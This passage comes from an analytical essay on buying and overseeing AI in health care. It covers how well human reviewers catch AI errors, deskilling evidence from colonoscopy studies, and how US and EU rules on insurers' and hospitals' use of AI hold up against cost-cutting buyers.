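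Later results are more favourable to combining human professionals with AI. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites a second trial in which GPT-4 modestly improved physicians' work on patient care. It also cites research that suggests training and better-designed collaboration increase the benefit. In the Swedish screening trial, radiologists working with AI found more cancers than pairs of radiologists working without it.

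Price, the legal scholar quoted earlier, describes an experiment by Himabindu Lakkaraju and Chiara Farronato that may explain some of the variation. Physicians did better than the model alone when they received a lot of accurate information about why it had made its recommendation. They did worse than the model when they received only a little accurate information, or detailed information that was only partly accurate. A reviewer can improve on the model's results when she can tell which recommendations to distrust. Otherwise she may approve bad recommendations and overrule good ones.

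Even a poor check can be worth paying for when the software is less accurate than a human. Suppose reviewers in the $4 scan example caught 39% of the extra errors, the share of AI-missed cancers that readers caught in the mammogram study. A $15 check would then prevent $78 of harm per scan. But a buyer who bears a tenth of that harm would recover only $7.80, and would prefer a cheaper check that catches less.

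### Nobody seems to have tested insurers' reviewers

All of these experiments are about diagnosis. No published experiment appears to have tested how many errors insurance reviewers catch when some of the AI recommendations they check are deliberately wrong. According to Stanford Health Policy, Michelle Mello and her colleagues worry that these reviewers may lack the time, expertise and incentives to check recommendations well, but this is a judgment about working conditions rather than a measurement of reviewers' performance.

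The diagnostic experiments could overstate or understate how well an insurer's reviewer catches the software's mistakes. She compares a file with written criteria, which should be easier than spotting a faint tumour. But she never meets the patient, and her employer usually saves money when she agrees with a recommendation to refuse, whereas the doctors in the experiments had no financial reason to accept a wrong answer. A recommendation to refuse may also be harder to check than one to approve. If the software has missed a page about a wound that isn't healing, the reviewer has to find that page herself, much as a radiologist has to find the cancer that the AI didn't mark.

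### Designing for the person who will really check

Price warns regulators as well as designers that the person checking an AI may lack time and training. He gives the example of the FDA's 2022 guidance on software that advises clinicians. By law, some of this software falls outside the agency's authority if the professional can evaluate its advice independently. The agency reasoned that people would rely on the software in an emergency or if it offered only one answer, so it denied the exemption to products of either kind and required the rest to show plenty of supporting information. Price replies that a hurried professional may ignore that information and choose the first option listed.

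People also disagree about what the reviewer is for. A hospital may want her to raise accuracy across all its patients, while each patient wants her to put that patient first. Doctors may want to stay in charge to protect their jobs and standing. Price warns that this conflict can go unnoticed unless somebody settles it in the design. An insurer might want its reviewer only to provide a signature that satisfies the rules.

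His answer is that some systems should work almost regardless of who checks them or how well. A maker would have to either test its product with ordinary staff working at their usual speed or show that the software is safe even if the sign-off catches nothing. Some products would fail both tests. They could still be useful to a specialist with an hour to spare, but a purchaser shouldn't buy them to save that specialist's time.

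### What a real review needs

Anyone can check whether a promised review is possible by multiplying the number of cases by the minutes each needs. Two of the WISeR companies denied more than 20,000 requests in three months. Spending ten minutes on each would take about 3,300 hours, which is three months' work for roughly seven full-time clinicians. At $120 an hour, each review would cost $20. Denying a $1,000 treatment can earn the company $225, so these companies can afford to read the files. Cost pressure on the reviewer is worst where each decision is worth little, as with Cigna's small bills.

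The reviewer also needs information that the AI didn't have. Tools that predict when a patient can leave a rehabilitation hospital rarely have data on who will look after her at home, according to Stanford Health Policy. A reviewer can fill that gap by phoning the family, but not by reading only the software's summary. The doctors checking prescription renewals in Utah have the same problem.

The reviewer also has to be free to disagree with the system. *Beyond Automation*, a paper on medical responsibility, says a clinician needs authority and independence to challenge a system, as well as knowledge, time and information. An employer can take away that freedom without forbidding disagreement, for example by setting a target like naviHealth's, which was to keep patients' length of stay within 1% of the algorithm's prediction. Cigna sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard showing how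 fast they had cleared PxDx cases.

*A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her* (Rucker and Armstrong, 2024) describes Debby Day, who reviewed cases at the company for nearly 15 years. She checked recommendations from nurses, not an AI, but someone checking an AI's would face the same pressure. Day looked up guidelines and read patients' records. She once found that a nurse had entered a mother as the patient instead of her newborn, who needed tests for epilepsy and would almost certainly have been refused them if Day hadn't corrected the error. She also cleared fewer cases than many of her colleagues, and she says her bosses warned her in late 2020 to work faster or risk losing her job.

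Thomas Dratsch, who led the 2023 mammography experiment, suggested to RSNA, the radiologists' society, that people rely less on a machine when they feel accountable for their own decisions. An employer who wanted careful reviews would therefore score reviewers on how often they were right rather than how fast they worked. *Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization* recommends that institutions specify who reviews a decision, when, with what information and power to reverse it, and how they record the review.

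The record should include how often reviewers disagree with the software, although that number is hard to interpret alone. A 2% disagreement rate could mean that the software is wrong 2% of the time and reviewers catch every mistake, or that it is wrong 10% of the time and they catch a fifth of its mistakes. A purchaser could distinguish these cases as the researchers in Pakistan did, by slipping known errors into the ordinary workload and counting how many the reviewers catch, then correcting the rest before they affect a patient. Reviewing two hundred planted cases at ten minutes each would take 33 hours. Without such a test, the high agreement between doctors and the AI in Utah could reflect good software, inattentive doctors or both.

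## Does reliance on AI wear away the skills needed when it fails?

A reviewer can catch the software's mistakes only if she can still do the work herself, and using the software may leave her with too little practice to keep that skill. Experienced staff may get worse at working unaided after using AI regularly, which researchers call *deskilling*. Trainees may never learn the work because AI has always done it for them (*never-skilling*). Hospitals may also cut posts and train fewer people, so that nobody is left to take over when the software fails.

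Deskilling should be easier to repair than a failure to learn the skill in the first place or the loss of staff posts. *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, points out that deskilling shows up as a decline from the person's earlier level, and that the obvious remedy is to restore the missing practice. A trainee who never learned the skill has no earlier level to compare with. Lost posts are easy to count, but a hospital may need years to fill them again.

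### The Polish colonoscopy study

During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for and removes *adenomas*, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of her skill is the share of examinations in which she finds at least one. AI systems can now mark suspicious spots on her screen as she works.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that started using AI in colonoscopies in late 2021. The system then switched on automatically on some days and off on others, so the same doctors worked both with and without it. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it with those done without it in the three months after. They left out the first 100 examinations at each centre, when staff were still getting used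 to the system. All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged 28 years' experience.

| | Examinations | Adenoma found | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | 795 | 226 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, AI off | 648 | 145 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, AI on | 734 | 186 | 25.3% |

The rate at which doctors found adenomas without AI fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for differences between the patients, the odds ratio was 0.69, which would lower a 28.4% chance of finding an adenoma to about 21.5%. Even when they used AI, the doctors found adenomas no more often than they had before it was introduced.

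The main weakness is that nobody randomly assigned doctors to work with or without AI, so anything else that changed that winter could have caused the drop. The number of examinations, for example, rose from 795 to 1,382, mainly because Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022 and the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggests in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) that busier or more tired doctors may have missed more. That would also explain why they did no better with AI than they previously had without it. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that the researchers had no record of how long doctors spent looking, which can make a large difference to what they find.

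The size of the fall also varied widely between centres. Detection fell from 39.7% to 27.6% at one centre but only from 21.7% to 20.9% at another. The two centres with the highest initial rates had the largest falls, as one would expect if chance had raised their rates in the first three months. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge this possibility.

Osmani also doubts that someone with 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and thinks the doctors may have changed their habits instead. Zhou describes an experiment that gives this some support. Doctors' eyes moved around the screen less when AI was on, so they may get used to waiting for the software to highlight something. Patients examined without AI are no better off if the cause is habit, but a habit is probably easier to reverse than a loss of skill.

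*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports a further objection, that neither the number of adenomas per examination nor the number of advanced ones fell significantly. This objection is only partly convincing. Adenomas per examination fell from 0.54 to 0.43, a drop of about 20%. That is nearly the same proportion as the drop in the detection rate, so the study may have been too small to confirm the decline. But the number of advanced adenomas, the most dangerous kind, didn't change at all. When other doctors wrote in to criticize the study, the researchers replied that they had meant to generate hypotheses, not settle the question.

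### What later studies found

A Norwegian trial has since found no lasting loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted the examinations that found a growth of at least 5 millimetres. Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study.

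| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The two studies may both be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it altogether. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may fade once the AI has gone. Alternatively, the experienced Norwegians may have had little to lose, since AI hadn't improved their detection and they may have mostly ignored it. The trial also can't rule out a moderate loss, because its confidence interval for the experienced doctors is compatible with a fall from 28.3% to about 23%.

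A Japanese study is closer to the Polish one because its doctors also kept switching between rooms with and without AI. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, analysed 4,712 colonoscopies over three years, performed by 53 doctors, according to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026). Detection without AI didn't decline. It kept improving among doctors who had been good at finding adenomas and stayed about the same among the weaker ones. An accompanying editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025), calls this reassuring but notes that the study covered a single centre and that the research team included developers of the AI.

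*Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter from doctors in Oxford, points out that in the same data, examinations without AI found more than twice as many invasive cancers as examinations with it. The letter suggests that AI distracts doctors with trivial growths. However, invasive cancers are usually easier to see than tiny adenomas, and the patients weren't randomised, so those examined without AI may have been sicker. Either way, a steady adenoma detection rate doesn't guarantee that doctors are still finding invasive cancers.

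Evidence from other specialties is much thinner. *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (2026) interviewed clinicians and physicists who felt they had become less sharp at planning by hand and checking quality. When someone raised the worry, a colleague answered, "Good luck selling that when we're 15% faster." Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* (2026) cites a survey in which 77% of American physicians and 70% of nurses feared losing skills through over-reliance on AI. Both findings are self-reports, and nobody tested the skills themselves. The same article describes accountants who had used automated, non-AI software for more than a decade and found they had forgotten several routine tasks when it was taken away. So people can lose skills after relying on a machine for a long time, but how quickly that happens in medicine is unclear.

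### Trainees who never learn

A doctor who has forgotten how to reason through a case may be able to relearn it, but one who never learned may not. Simar Bajaj, a medical student, and Joseph Sakran, a trauma surgeon, made this argument in August, according to *专家警示医学生过度依赖AI* (2026) on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Trainees asked to list the possible diagnoses used to struggle, leave some out and learn from the embarrassment. Now they can get a nearly perfect list from a chatbot, including possibilities they had never considered. Rachael Bedard, a physician who uses AI all the time, expresses a similar worry in The Straits Times' *AI made me a better doctor. It may be making doctors-in-training worse* (2026).

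Experiments outside medicine give some support to the idea that reliance on AI weakens skills. Scientific American describes a randomised trial by the AI company Anthropic in which 52 software engineers did a basic coding task, half of them with an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards, the AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%. The AI group did particularly badly on finding errors in code, which is the skill a person needs to supervise the software.

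*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) tested people on logic puzzles with a simulated assistant. People asked for help more often when it cost them less, and those who asked did worse once the assistant was gone. They may have been weaker to begin with, but the analysis links learning more closely to how much independent thinking people kept doing than to how often they asked. Other experiments have had mixed results. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) reviews several of them and cites one in which AI helped at the time but had no detectable effect, good or bad, on later unaided work.

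The inexperienced doctors in Norway fit that pattern. They found more with AI, but after Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for differences between patients, the doctors were no better afterwards than at the start. This result is uncertain because three of the seven did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. All seven had done at least 100 colonoscopies before the study, so the trial doesn't show how AI affects a doctor who has had it from her first day.

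### How lost skill changes the next purchase

Deskilling makes the human alternative worse, so AI looks better to a buyer even if it hasn't improved. Suppose the hospital in the scan example (2% errors for the radiologist, 3% for the $4 software) bears the full $20,000 of harm from each error, which gives it a strong reason to choose well. It buys the software only as an aid, which halves the radiologist's reading time and doesn't change her error rate. Suppose that after some years she can no longer spot what the software misses, and misreads 3% of scans with or without it.

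| Cost per scan, including harm from errors | At first | After she loses the skill |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist alone | $440 | $640 |
| Radiologist with AI | $424 | $624 |
| AI alone | $604 | $604 |

AI alone is easily the worst choice at first, but it becomes the best after the skill loss, even though the software has not changed. The hospital would be right to stop paying the radiologist, because she now adds $20 to the cost of each scan without improving accuracy. It would then spend $20 less on each scan than at the start, but patients would suffer $200 more harm.

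A buyer that bears only a tenth of the harm would drop the radiologist sooner. At first it has no reason to prefer either AI alone or the radiologist with AI, since each costs it $64 a scan. It would switch to AI alone as soon as her error rate rose above 2%.

The decision is also hard to reverse. Once a radiologist who costs $40 a scan makes no fewer errors than the software, the vendor can raise its price from $4 to almost $40 without losing the sale. If fewer people train because there are fewer posts, the remaining radiologists will cost more. A hospital that pays to keep its staff in practice may lose them to a rival that didn't, so each hospital has a reason to leave the expense to others. If the software goes down, a radiologist who is out of practice makes ten more errors per 1,000 scans than she once did, and a hospital that has dismissed its radiologists can't read the scans at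 all.

No published study seems to have followed a hospital through this whole sequence. The Polish result, if it holds up, supports only the first step, in which unaided work gets worse.

Skill loss could also mislead a careful buyer who waits for a trial. Budzyń and colleagues point out that a trial run at their centres after AI arrived would have compared 25.3% with AI to 22.4% without it, and shown a gain of about three points, small enough to be chance. But 25.3% is about three points lower than the 28.4% that the same doctors used to achieve unaided. They suggest that published trials may have exaggerated AI's benefit by comparing it with doctors whose skills it had already weakened.

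That probably explains only part of the benefit. Zhou notes that it depends on whether the unaided doctors in each trial had been using AI, which one would have to check trial by trial. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a trial in which AI raised detection from 40.4% to 54.8%, a gain more than twice the Polish drop. Still, a buyer can guard against the problem cheaply by recording how well its staff do before the AI arrives, because without that figure it may never find out that they have got worse.

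### Skills that can safely go

Some skills aren't worth keeping. In Tanner (2026), *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*, the surgeon Nabil Chehade recalls worrying that colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery wouldn't know how to open an abdomen when something went wrong. Fifteen or twenty years later, surgeons can deal with many of those complications without opening the abdomen.

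In a letter with the same title as the Polish study, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) describe the change more generally as *skill reallocation*. If AI reliably spots growths, a doctor can focus more on exposing the whole lining of the bowel and deciding which growths matter. They think this becomes dangerous only when a hospital fails to preserve the skills people need if the AI is unavailable or wrong.

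I think that condition is harder to meet with AI than with keyhole surgery. A surgeon usually knows when an operation has gone wrong and can call for help, but a doctor whose software has missed a growth gets no warning. She can safely give up a skill if the software rarely fails, or if its failures are obvious and someone else can step in, but not if only that skill would reveal a failure.

AI may also build skill. The stronger Japanese doctors got better at working without AI after it arrived, though they might have improved anyway over three years. *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (2026) cites a randomised trial in which students learned more from an AI tutor than from active learning in class. That tutor was meant to teach, whereas hospitals usually buy AI to work faster.

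Radiology jobs have so far not disappeared as feared. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists because AI would do better within five or ten years. *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the number of active radiologists in the United States has grown by about 10% over ten years. There were 7,469 open job postings in May 2026, of which 1,470 had been open for more than 60 days. Average pay rose 9% in a year to $571,000 in 2025. Hinton has since said that his forecast was only about analysing images. Radiologists also advise other doctors, monitor patients and carry out procedures.

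These figures show that AI hasn't removed the need for radiologists, but they don't show whether radiologists read scans as well without AI as they used to. Part of the demand comes from payment rules. Medicare and Medicaid (the public programme for people on low incomes) pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading. If that rule changed, as some hospital leaders would like, the number of radiology posts could change quickly.

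AI may first replace the jobs in which beginners learn. O'Donnell and Jones (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*, warn that AI may be "eliminating the way in" by absorbing routine work. They run training programmes, so they have an interest in the warning, and their own figures show a shortage of staff. The San Francisco Bay Area has about 2,920 technologists who take X-rays and other scans, roughly 600 fewer than they would expect for a labour market of its size.

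### Keeping people in practice

Most proposals would have people work without AI from time to time. Van de Sande and colleagues want hospitals to schedule periods with the AI switched off, in routine work or in simulation, and to audit performance separately with and without it. Bajaj and Sakran want trainees to handle some cases entirely without AI, much as the US aviation regulator recommends that pilots regularly fly by hand. Diaz (2026), in *Hospitals face a new AI dilemma*, reports that hospitals are adding safeguards to preserve physicians' skills and independent judgment.

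There is little evidence that any of this works. Mori told Scientific American that "there is no established solution against deskilling right now". The colonoscopy studies come closest to testing it, although nobody designed them to. After AI arrived, the Polish doctors still did 47% of their examinations without it. That is far more unaided practice than any hospital is likely to schedule, yet their unaided detection fell. Unaided detection did not fall in Japan, where half the rooms had no AI. If the Polish drop was real, regular days without AI may not be enough, and doctors may need a longer break from it or feedback on what they missed.

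A proper test would randomly assign doctors who use AI to different amounts of unaided work, then compare how well they do without AI a year later. Researchers could also test having a radiologist write down her own reading before seeing the software's. She would keep practising and her patients would still benefit from the AI, but the hospital would lose most of the time it had hoped to save.

Scheduled practice would be cheap by comparison. In the scan example, an unaided reading costs $16 more than an aided one, so having the radiologist read one scan in 20 without AI would add an average of 80 cents a scan. For the hospital that bears all the harm, losing her skill costs $180 a scan, so the practice would be worth paying for even if it had only a small chance of preserving that skill. The buyer that bears a tenth of the harm loses nothing if she loses her skill, because AI alone already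 suited it just as well. It therefore has no reason to spend the 80 cents.

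## Do safety rules hold when the buyer gains from cutting costs?

A buyer that bears only a tenth of the harm won't spend 80 cents a scan to keep its radiologists in practice unless someone forces it to. Regulators, legislators and courts have written many rules for AI in health care, and most work well enough when a hospital is careful. A buyer intent on saving money is a harder test. Could it follow the wording of a rule while using a system in ways that haven't been validated, and who would notice?

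### Device law binds the maker

In the United States, the FDA authorises medical software for the intended use its maker declares. The maker breaks the law if it promotes the software for another use, but doctors can generally use it that way legally. The U.S. Code section *Practice of medicine* (2024) protects a practitioner's authority to use "any legally marketed device" on a patient "for any condition or disease".

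A clinic that uses the adult eye software on children therefore doesn't break device law, and neither does an emergency doctor who takes the lack of a stroke alert to mean there is no stroke. Congress had good reason to allow this, since doctors often have to treat people on whom nobody has tested the product. But the section of the law describes one practitioner and one patient, and a hospital can make the same choice for ten thousand patients at once without telling the FDA. Hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused, but few such reports are likely because a missed diagnosis seldom looks like a device failure.

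Using a device only as authorised doesn't guarantee that it has been tested either. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) reports about 1,450 authorised AI devices. The FDA cleared most of them because they were "substantially equivalent" to a product already on sale. Makers can also agree a plan for future changes with the agency and then update the software without a new submission. As of June 2026, the FDA did not appear to have authorised any device that uses generative AI, so the note-writing software in most American hospitals hasn't been through this review.

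Software that only advises a professional can be exempt from device law if the professional can check the basis of its advice and it doesn't analyse medical images or signals such as heart tracings. The 2022 guidance that Price criticised didn't exempt software that gave a single answer. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) replaced it in January and is looser. The FDA now doesn't intend to enforce the device rules on such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. In those cases it doesn't expect the maker to submit the product for review or register it, as Bipartisan Policy Center (2025) explains, so there may be no public record of the product.

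Under the FDA's guidance, software that estimates a patient's future risk of heart trouble from her weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test can go unreviewed, but software that predicts heart trouble within 24 hours remains a regulated device, because a professional in a hurry is unlikely to check the prediction. The FDA also recommends that makers describe their data and validation results in plain language, so that a doctor can judge whether the software suits her patients.

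The FDA's distinction depends on what the maker intends. If a hospital buys the long-term risk calculator and gives its doctors 30 seconds to read the result, it recreates the time pressure that worried the FDA, but the software's legal status doesn't change. Healthcare Innovation's *AI at the Bedside* observes that the distinction leaves health systems with more responsibility for evaluating these tools. But health systems save money if they skip the evaluation.

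### Why insurers' software escapes

Insurers don't need a regulator's authorisation to use review software, so there is no intended use to depart from. The law exempts software for "administrative support of a health care facility", which, as quoted in FDA's *Digital Health Policy Navigator*, includes claims information and "determination of health benefit eligibility". The FDA also gives insurance claims processing as an example of software that isn't a device.

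Jennifer Oliva, a law professor at Indiana University, thinks the FDA could regulate these tools anyway. According to The Regulatory Review's *Algorithms Deny Humans Health Care* (2025), she argues that software which accepts or refuses coverage in effect makes a treatment decision. She adds that insurers can't use the exemption for advisory software while keeping their algorithms secret, because a professional couldn't check the basis of the advice.

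The wording gives Oliva some support. An insurer isn't a health care facility, and checking whether a patient is eligible for benefits isn't obviously the same as judging whether she needs three more weeks of nursing. But the definition of a device covers products intended for diagnosing or treating disease, and an insurer will answer that it decides only what to pay for. Oliva's fallback, according to The Regulatory Review's *When Algorithms Decide Who Gets Health Care* (2026), is for the FDA to read "intended use" as including software that controls access to treatment, or for Congress to write that into the statute. Neither has happened, and the FDA has lately been moving in the opposite direction.

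### Medicare's rule for private plans

Since January 2024, Medicare Advantage plans have had to base decisions about medical necessity on each patient's circumstances, and a clinician with relevant expertise has had to review every such denial. A CMS memo that February said plans must consider the patient's medical history, her doctor's recommendations and the clinical notes. An algorithm that relies on a larger data set instead "would not be compliant", according to the memo as quoted by AAMC, the association of American medical schools. CMS gave the example of an algorithm that predicts length of stay, and said the prediction can't by itself justify ending a patient's care after hospital. Families suing UnitedHealth allege that it used nH Predict in much the same way.

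A plan that wants to save money can still meet the rule's wording if a doctor opens the file, reads an AI-written summary and agrees with it. Oliva points out that CMS hasn't said how free the reviewer must be to overrule the software, or how much the plan must reveal about the software's design and testing. Mello and colleagues add that plans don't have to set up any process to ensure they meet the standards.

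The rule had no visible effect on how often the largest insurer, UnitedHealthcare, refused nursing-facility care. In June 2024, five months after the rule took effect, the insurer refused about the same share of requests as in 2022. This is weak evidence, because the insurer may have been complying all along, or may have started refusing different patients. In late 2024, CMS proposed further protections, including a requirement that plans provide services equitably whether people or automated systems made the decisions, but it left them out of the rule it finalized in April 2025.

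### What the states forbid

State legislators have been more active. The table's entries for the first four states come from the Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026). The entries for the last two come from the text of the new laws, the Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 26-1139* (2026) and the Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Second Substitute Senate Bill 5395* (2026).

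| State | Limit on denials for lack of medical necessity | What the state can see |
|---|---|---|
| California | A competent licensed clinician decides; AI can't be the sole means | Agencies can inspect the tools |
| Arizona | A clinician reviews independently; no other source can be the sole basis | No AI reporting duty |
| Maryland | The tool must take account of the patient's own history and circumstances | The state can inspect and audit the tools |
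| Texas | AI can't make the denial; insurers may use it for administration and fraud detection | The insurance commissioner can inspect the tools at any time |
| Colorado (from January 2027) | No denial solely on AI output without a competent clinician's review and approval | Audit logs, and a written account of where the insurer uses AI and who reviews it |
| Washington | Only a licensed clinician who has considered the patient's history can deny; AI can't be the sole means | A yearly report of the share of denials "aided by" AI |

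A rule that bans AI only as the "sole" basis for a refusal is easy to satisfy, because a doctor's signature is enough to comply. Cigna's doctors signed each refusal in an average of 1.2 seconds, and such a rule might have permitted that. Washington's wording is better because it requires the clinician to evaluate "the specific clinical issues" by considering the doctor's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances, which nobody can do in 1.2 seconds. Colorado requires "review and approval" by someone competent but doesn't specify what that person must read.

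Definitions also matter, because Cigna says its system isn't AI. Washington defines AI as machine learning and related technologies, which would probably leave out a list of matching diagnoses and procedures. Its legislators covered this gap by also barring any "algorithm" from denying care without human review. Arizona's law avoids the problem by not naming a technology.

Colorado and Washington both bar AI systems from basing decisions "solely" on group data. Almost any predictive model could meet that rule. An insurer using nH Predict could truthfully say that the forecast drew on the patient's own data, even if the forecast took no account of a wound that wasn't healing.

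Several of these laws require periodic reviews of a tool's accuracy, but the insurer conducts them. None of the six sets a minimum time for a clinician's review or requires a test of how many errors reviewers catch. In InsuranceNewsNet's *How artificial intelligence controls your health insurance coverage*, Oliva criticizes state laws in general for not requiring a neutral expert to examine an algorithm before an insurer uses it. According to KFF, regulators in at least 25 states have adopted guidance that lets them ask an insurer for its validation and testing records. That would help if they asked routinely and had staff who could evaluate the records.

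Washington's yearly report, first due in October 2026, is the most promising of the required disclosures because it should show how often denials are "aided by" AI. But the law doesn't define that phrase. An insurer that counts every case in which software summarised the file might look worse than a less scrupulous one that counts only cases in which the software recommended a refusal.

No state appears to have announced a penalty under these provisions. Most of the provisions are new, and California's, one of the oldest, dates from January 2025. The closest case came from the US Labor Department, which sued a large company that runs employers' health plans for denying claims in bulk without assessing them individually. KFF reports that the company settled and set up a fund to compensate patients. The case rested on decades-old rules about fair review of claims and did not necessarily involve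 AI.

### Where state law stops, and attempts to override it

The state laws don't cover many of the patients discussed so far. Most Americans with insurance through an employer are in plans the employer funds itself, and federal law generally exempts those plans from state insurance rules. States generally can't regulate Medicare either. Washington's new law therefore doesn't protect the retired carpenter whose request for a back injection went to a WISeR company in that state, and the families suing over nH Predict couldn't have relied on such a law.

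President Trump's administration wants to narrow the states' role further. An executive order in December 2025 told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that it considers too burdensome, and the Commerce Department to list such laws by 11 March 2026. Manatt Health's *Q2 2026 AI Policy and Health Care* (2026) reports that the list had not been published by mid-year. The Justice Department had brought one case, in Colorado, and it was unclear how the case would proceed because the state had since amended the law.

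An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself. Carmel Shachar of Harvard Law School has suggested that this power generally rests with Congress, which has declined to use it, according to PYMNTS. In 2025 Congress rejected a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. The administration has since asked for national standards that would replace "cumbersome" state AI laws but leave states their general powers to prevent fraud and protect consumers. KFF says it is unclear whether rules on insurers' reviews would survive. Those rules are still in force, but insurers may reasonably wonder how long they will last when deciding how much to spend on compliance.

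### What public buyers must check

Government agencies also buy AI, and the White House budget office issued instructions for them in April 2025. The instructions apply to "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a main basis for decisions with serious effects on people's rights or safety. Before using such a system, a federal agency must test it in a way that reflects the results it expects in real use. If the vendor won't share the model or its data, the agency must test the system by giving it cases and examining the answers. The agency must also assess the likely effects on people, monitor the system, train its operators and offer a way to appeal.

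This comes closer than device law to requiring evidence about the new use, but the agency judges its own compliance. Its chief AI officer can waive a requirement that would seriously impede critical operations, and a manager with a savings target will be tempted to describe most delays that way. The instructions also don't bind private hospitals and insurers, which buy much of the AI used in health care.

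How an agency scores bids can matter as much as what it tests. Under a method called *lowest price technically acceptable*, the agency sets a minimum standard and buys the cheapest product that meets it, so a vendor gains nothing from extra accuracy. For example, if the standard for scan-reading software is an error rate of at most 4% and two vendors qualify, the agency buys the cheaper product even if the other makes fewer errors.

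| | Price per scan | Error rate | Harm from errors per scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor A | $4 | 3% | $600 |
| Vendor B | $10 | 2% | $400 |

The agency has to choose A, which saves $6 a scan but does $200 more harm. With a limit of 2%, it would have bought B. The result depends on where the agency sets the limit and whether anyone measured the error rates on patients like its own. Congress recognized the general danger and in 2018 told civilian agencies to avoid this method where practicable when buying information technology or health care services, but it let them decide what was practicable.

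### Who pays when the tool is wrong

A patient harmed by a software error can sue the clinician for malpractice, the hospital for choosing or supervising the system badly, or the maker for selling a defective product. Healthcare Innovation notes that claims may now also allege inadequate validation or over-reliance on an algorithm. Either allegation would apply to a hospital that had used the software beyond what was tested. Courts have decided few such cases, so a hospital can't predict what share of the damages it would have to pay. A patient also has to discover that software was involved, and that it was wrong, before she can sue.

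Insurers have less to fear from lawsuits, because federal law generally limits a patient wrongly refused care by an employer's plan to the benefits she was owed. The Supreme Court confirmed this in *Aetna Health v. Davila* in 2004. If a plan wrongly refuses a $16,000 stay in a nursing facility and the patient goes home, falls and suffers $200,000 of harm, a court can order the plan to pay the $16,000 and perhaps her lawyers' fees, but usually not the $200,000. A plan that refuses care and pays only when it loses in court is therefore hardly worse off in those cases than one that approves the care at once, and it keeps the money when patients don't sue.

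States can use consumer law against vendors that exaggerate their products' accuracy. In 2024 the attorney general of Texas settled with Pieces Technologies, which sold hospitals software for summarising patients' records and had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 in 100,000. He said the figure was probably inaccurate, which the company denied. Pieces paid no fine but agreed to explain its accuracy measures to customers. Such laws protect hospitals from misleading claims, but do little when a hospital buys software without asking how accurate it is.

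### Europe puts duties on the user

Unlike American device law, the European Union's AI Act binds the organisation that uses a system, which the Act calls the *deployer*. A deployer of a high-risk system must follow the maker's instructions for use, monitor how the system performs, and assign oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it. If it controls the input data, it must make sure they suit the system's purpose. It must also keep the system's logs for at least six months, and stop using the system if it has reason to think that following the instructions creates a serious risk. A company that breaches these duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

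A European clinic that ignored an adults-only instruction would therefore itself be breaking the law. It would comply if the maker had written broad instructions based on thin evidence, although makers of high-risk systems have their own testing duties. The word "support" also leaves room for argument about how many minutes a reviewer needs.

The high-risk duties don't apply yet. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed them, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They now start on 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists, such as deciding who gets public benefits, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need safety certification, including many medical devices. A hospital or agency that buys a system today can use it for a year or more before these duties apply.

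The list also has a gap. It covers public bodies that use AI to grant, reduce or reclaim benefits, including health care. For private health insurance, it covers only risk assessment and pricing, so a private insurer's software for refusing claims may not be high-risk.

An older European rule may constrain that insurer more. Data protection law gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to a significant decision based solely on automated processing. "Solely" has the same weakness here as in the American state laws, but the EU's Court of Justice read it strictly in a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German company whose credit scores lenders use. The court held that producing the score can itself be the automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it, even though the lender formally makes the final decision. By the same reasoning, a refusal would still count as an automated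 decision if a doctor signed it but took it almost entirely from the software.

The rules on compensation are changing too. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to adopt a new product liability directive, which treats software as a product and makes its maker liable for harm caused by defects, without proof of carelessness. Courts will be able to presume a defect when the technology is too complex for the injured person to prove one. Makers will therefore bear more of the cost of harm, but the liability of a hospital that used the product outside its instructions will still depend on each country's own law.

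### When rules keep out something better

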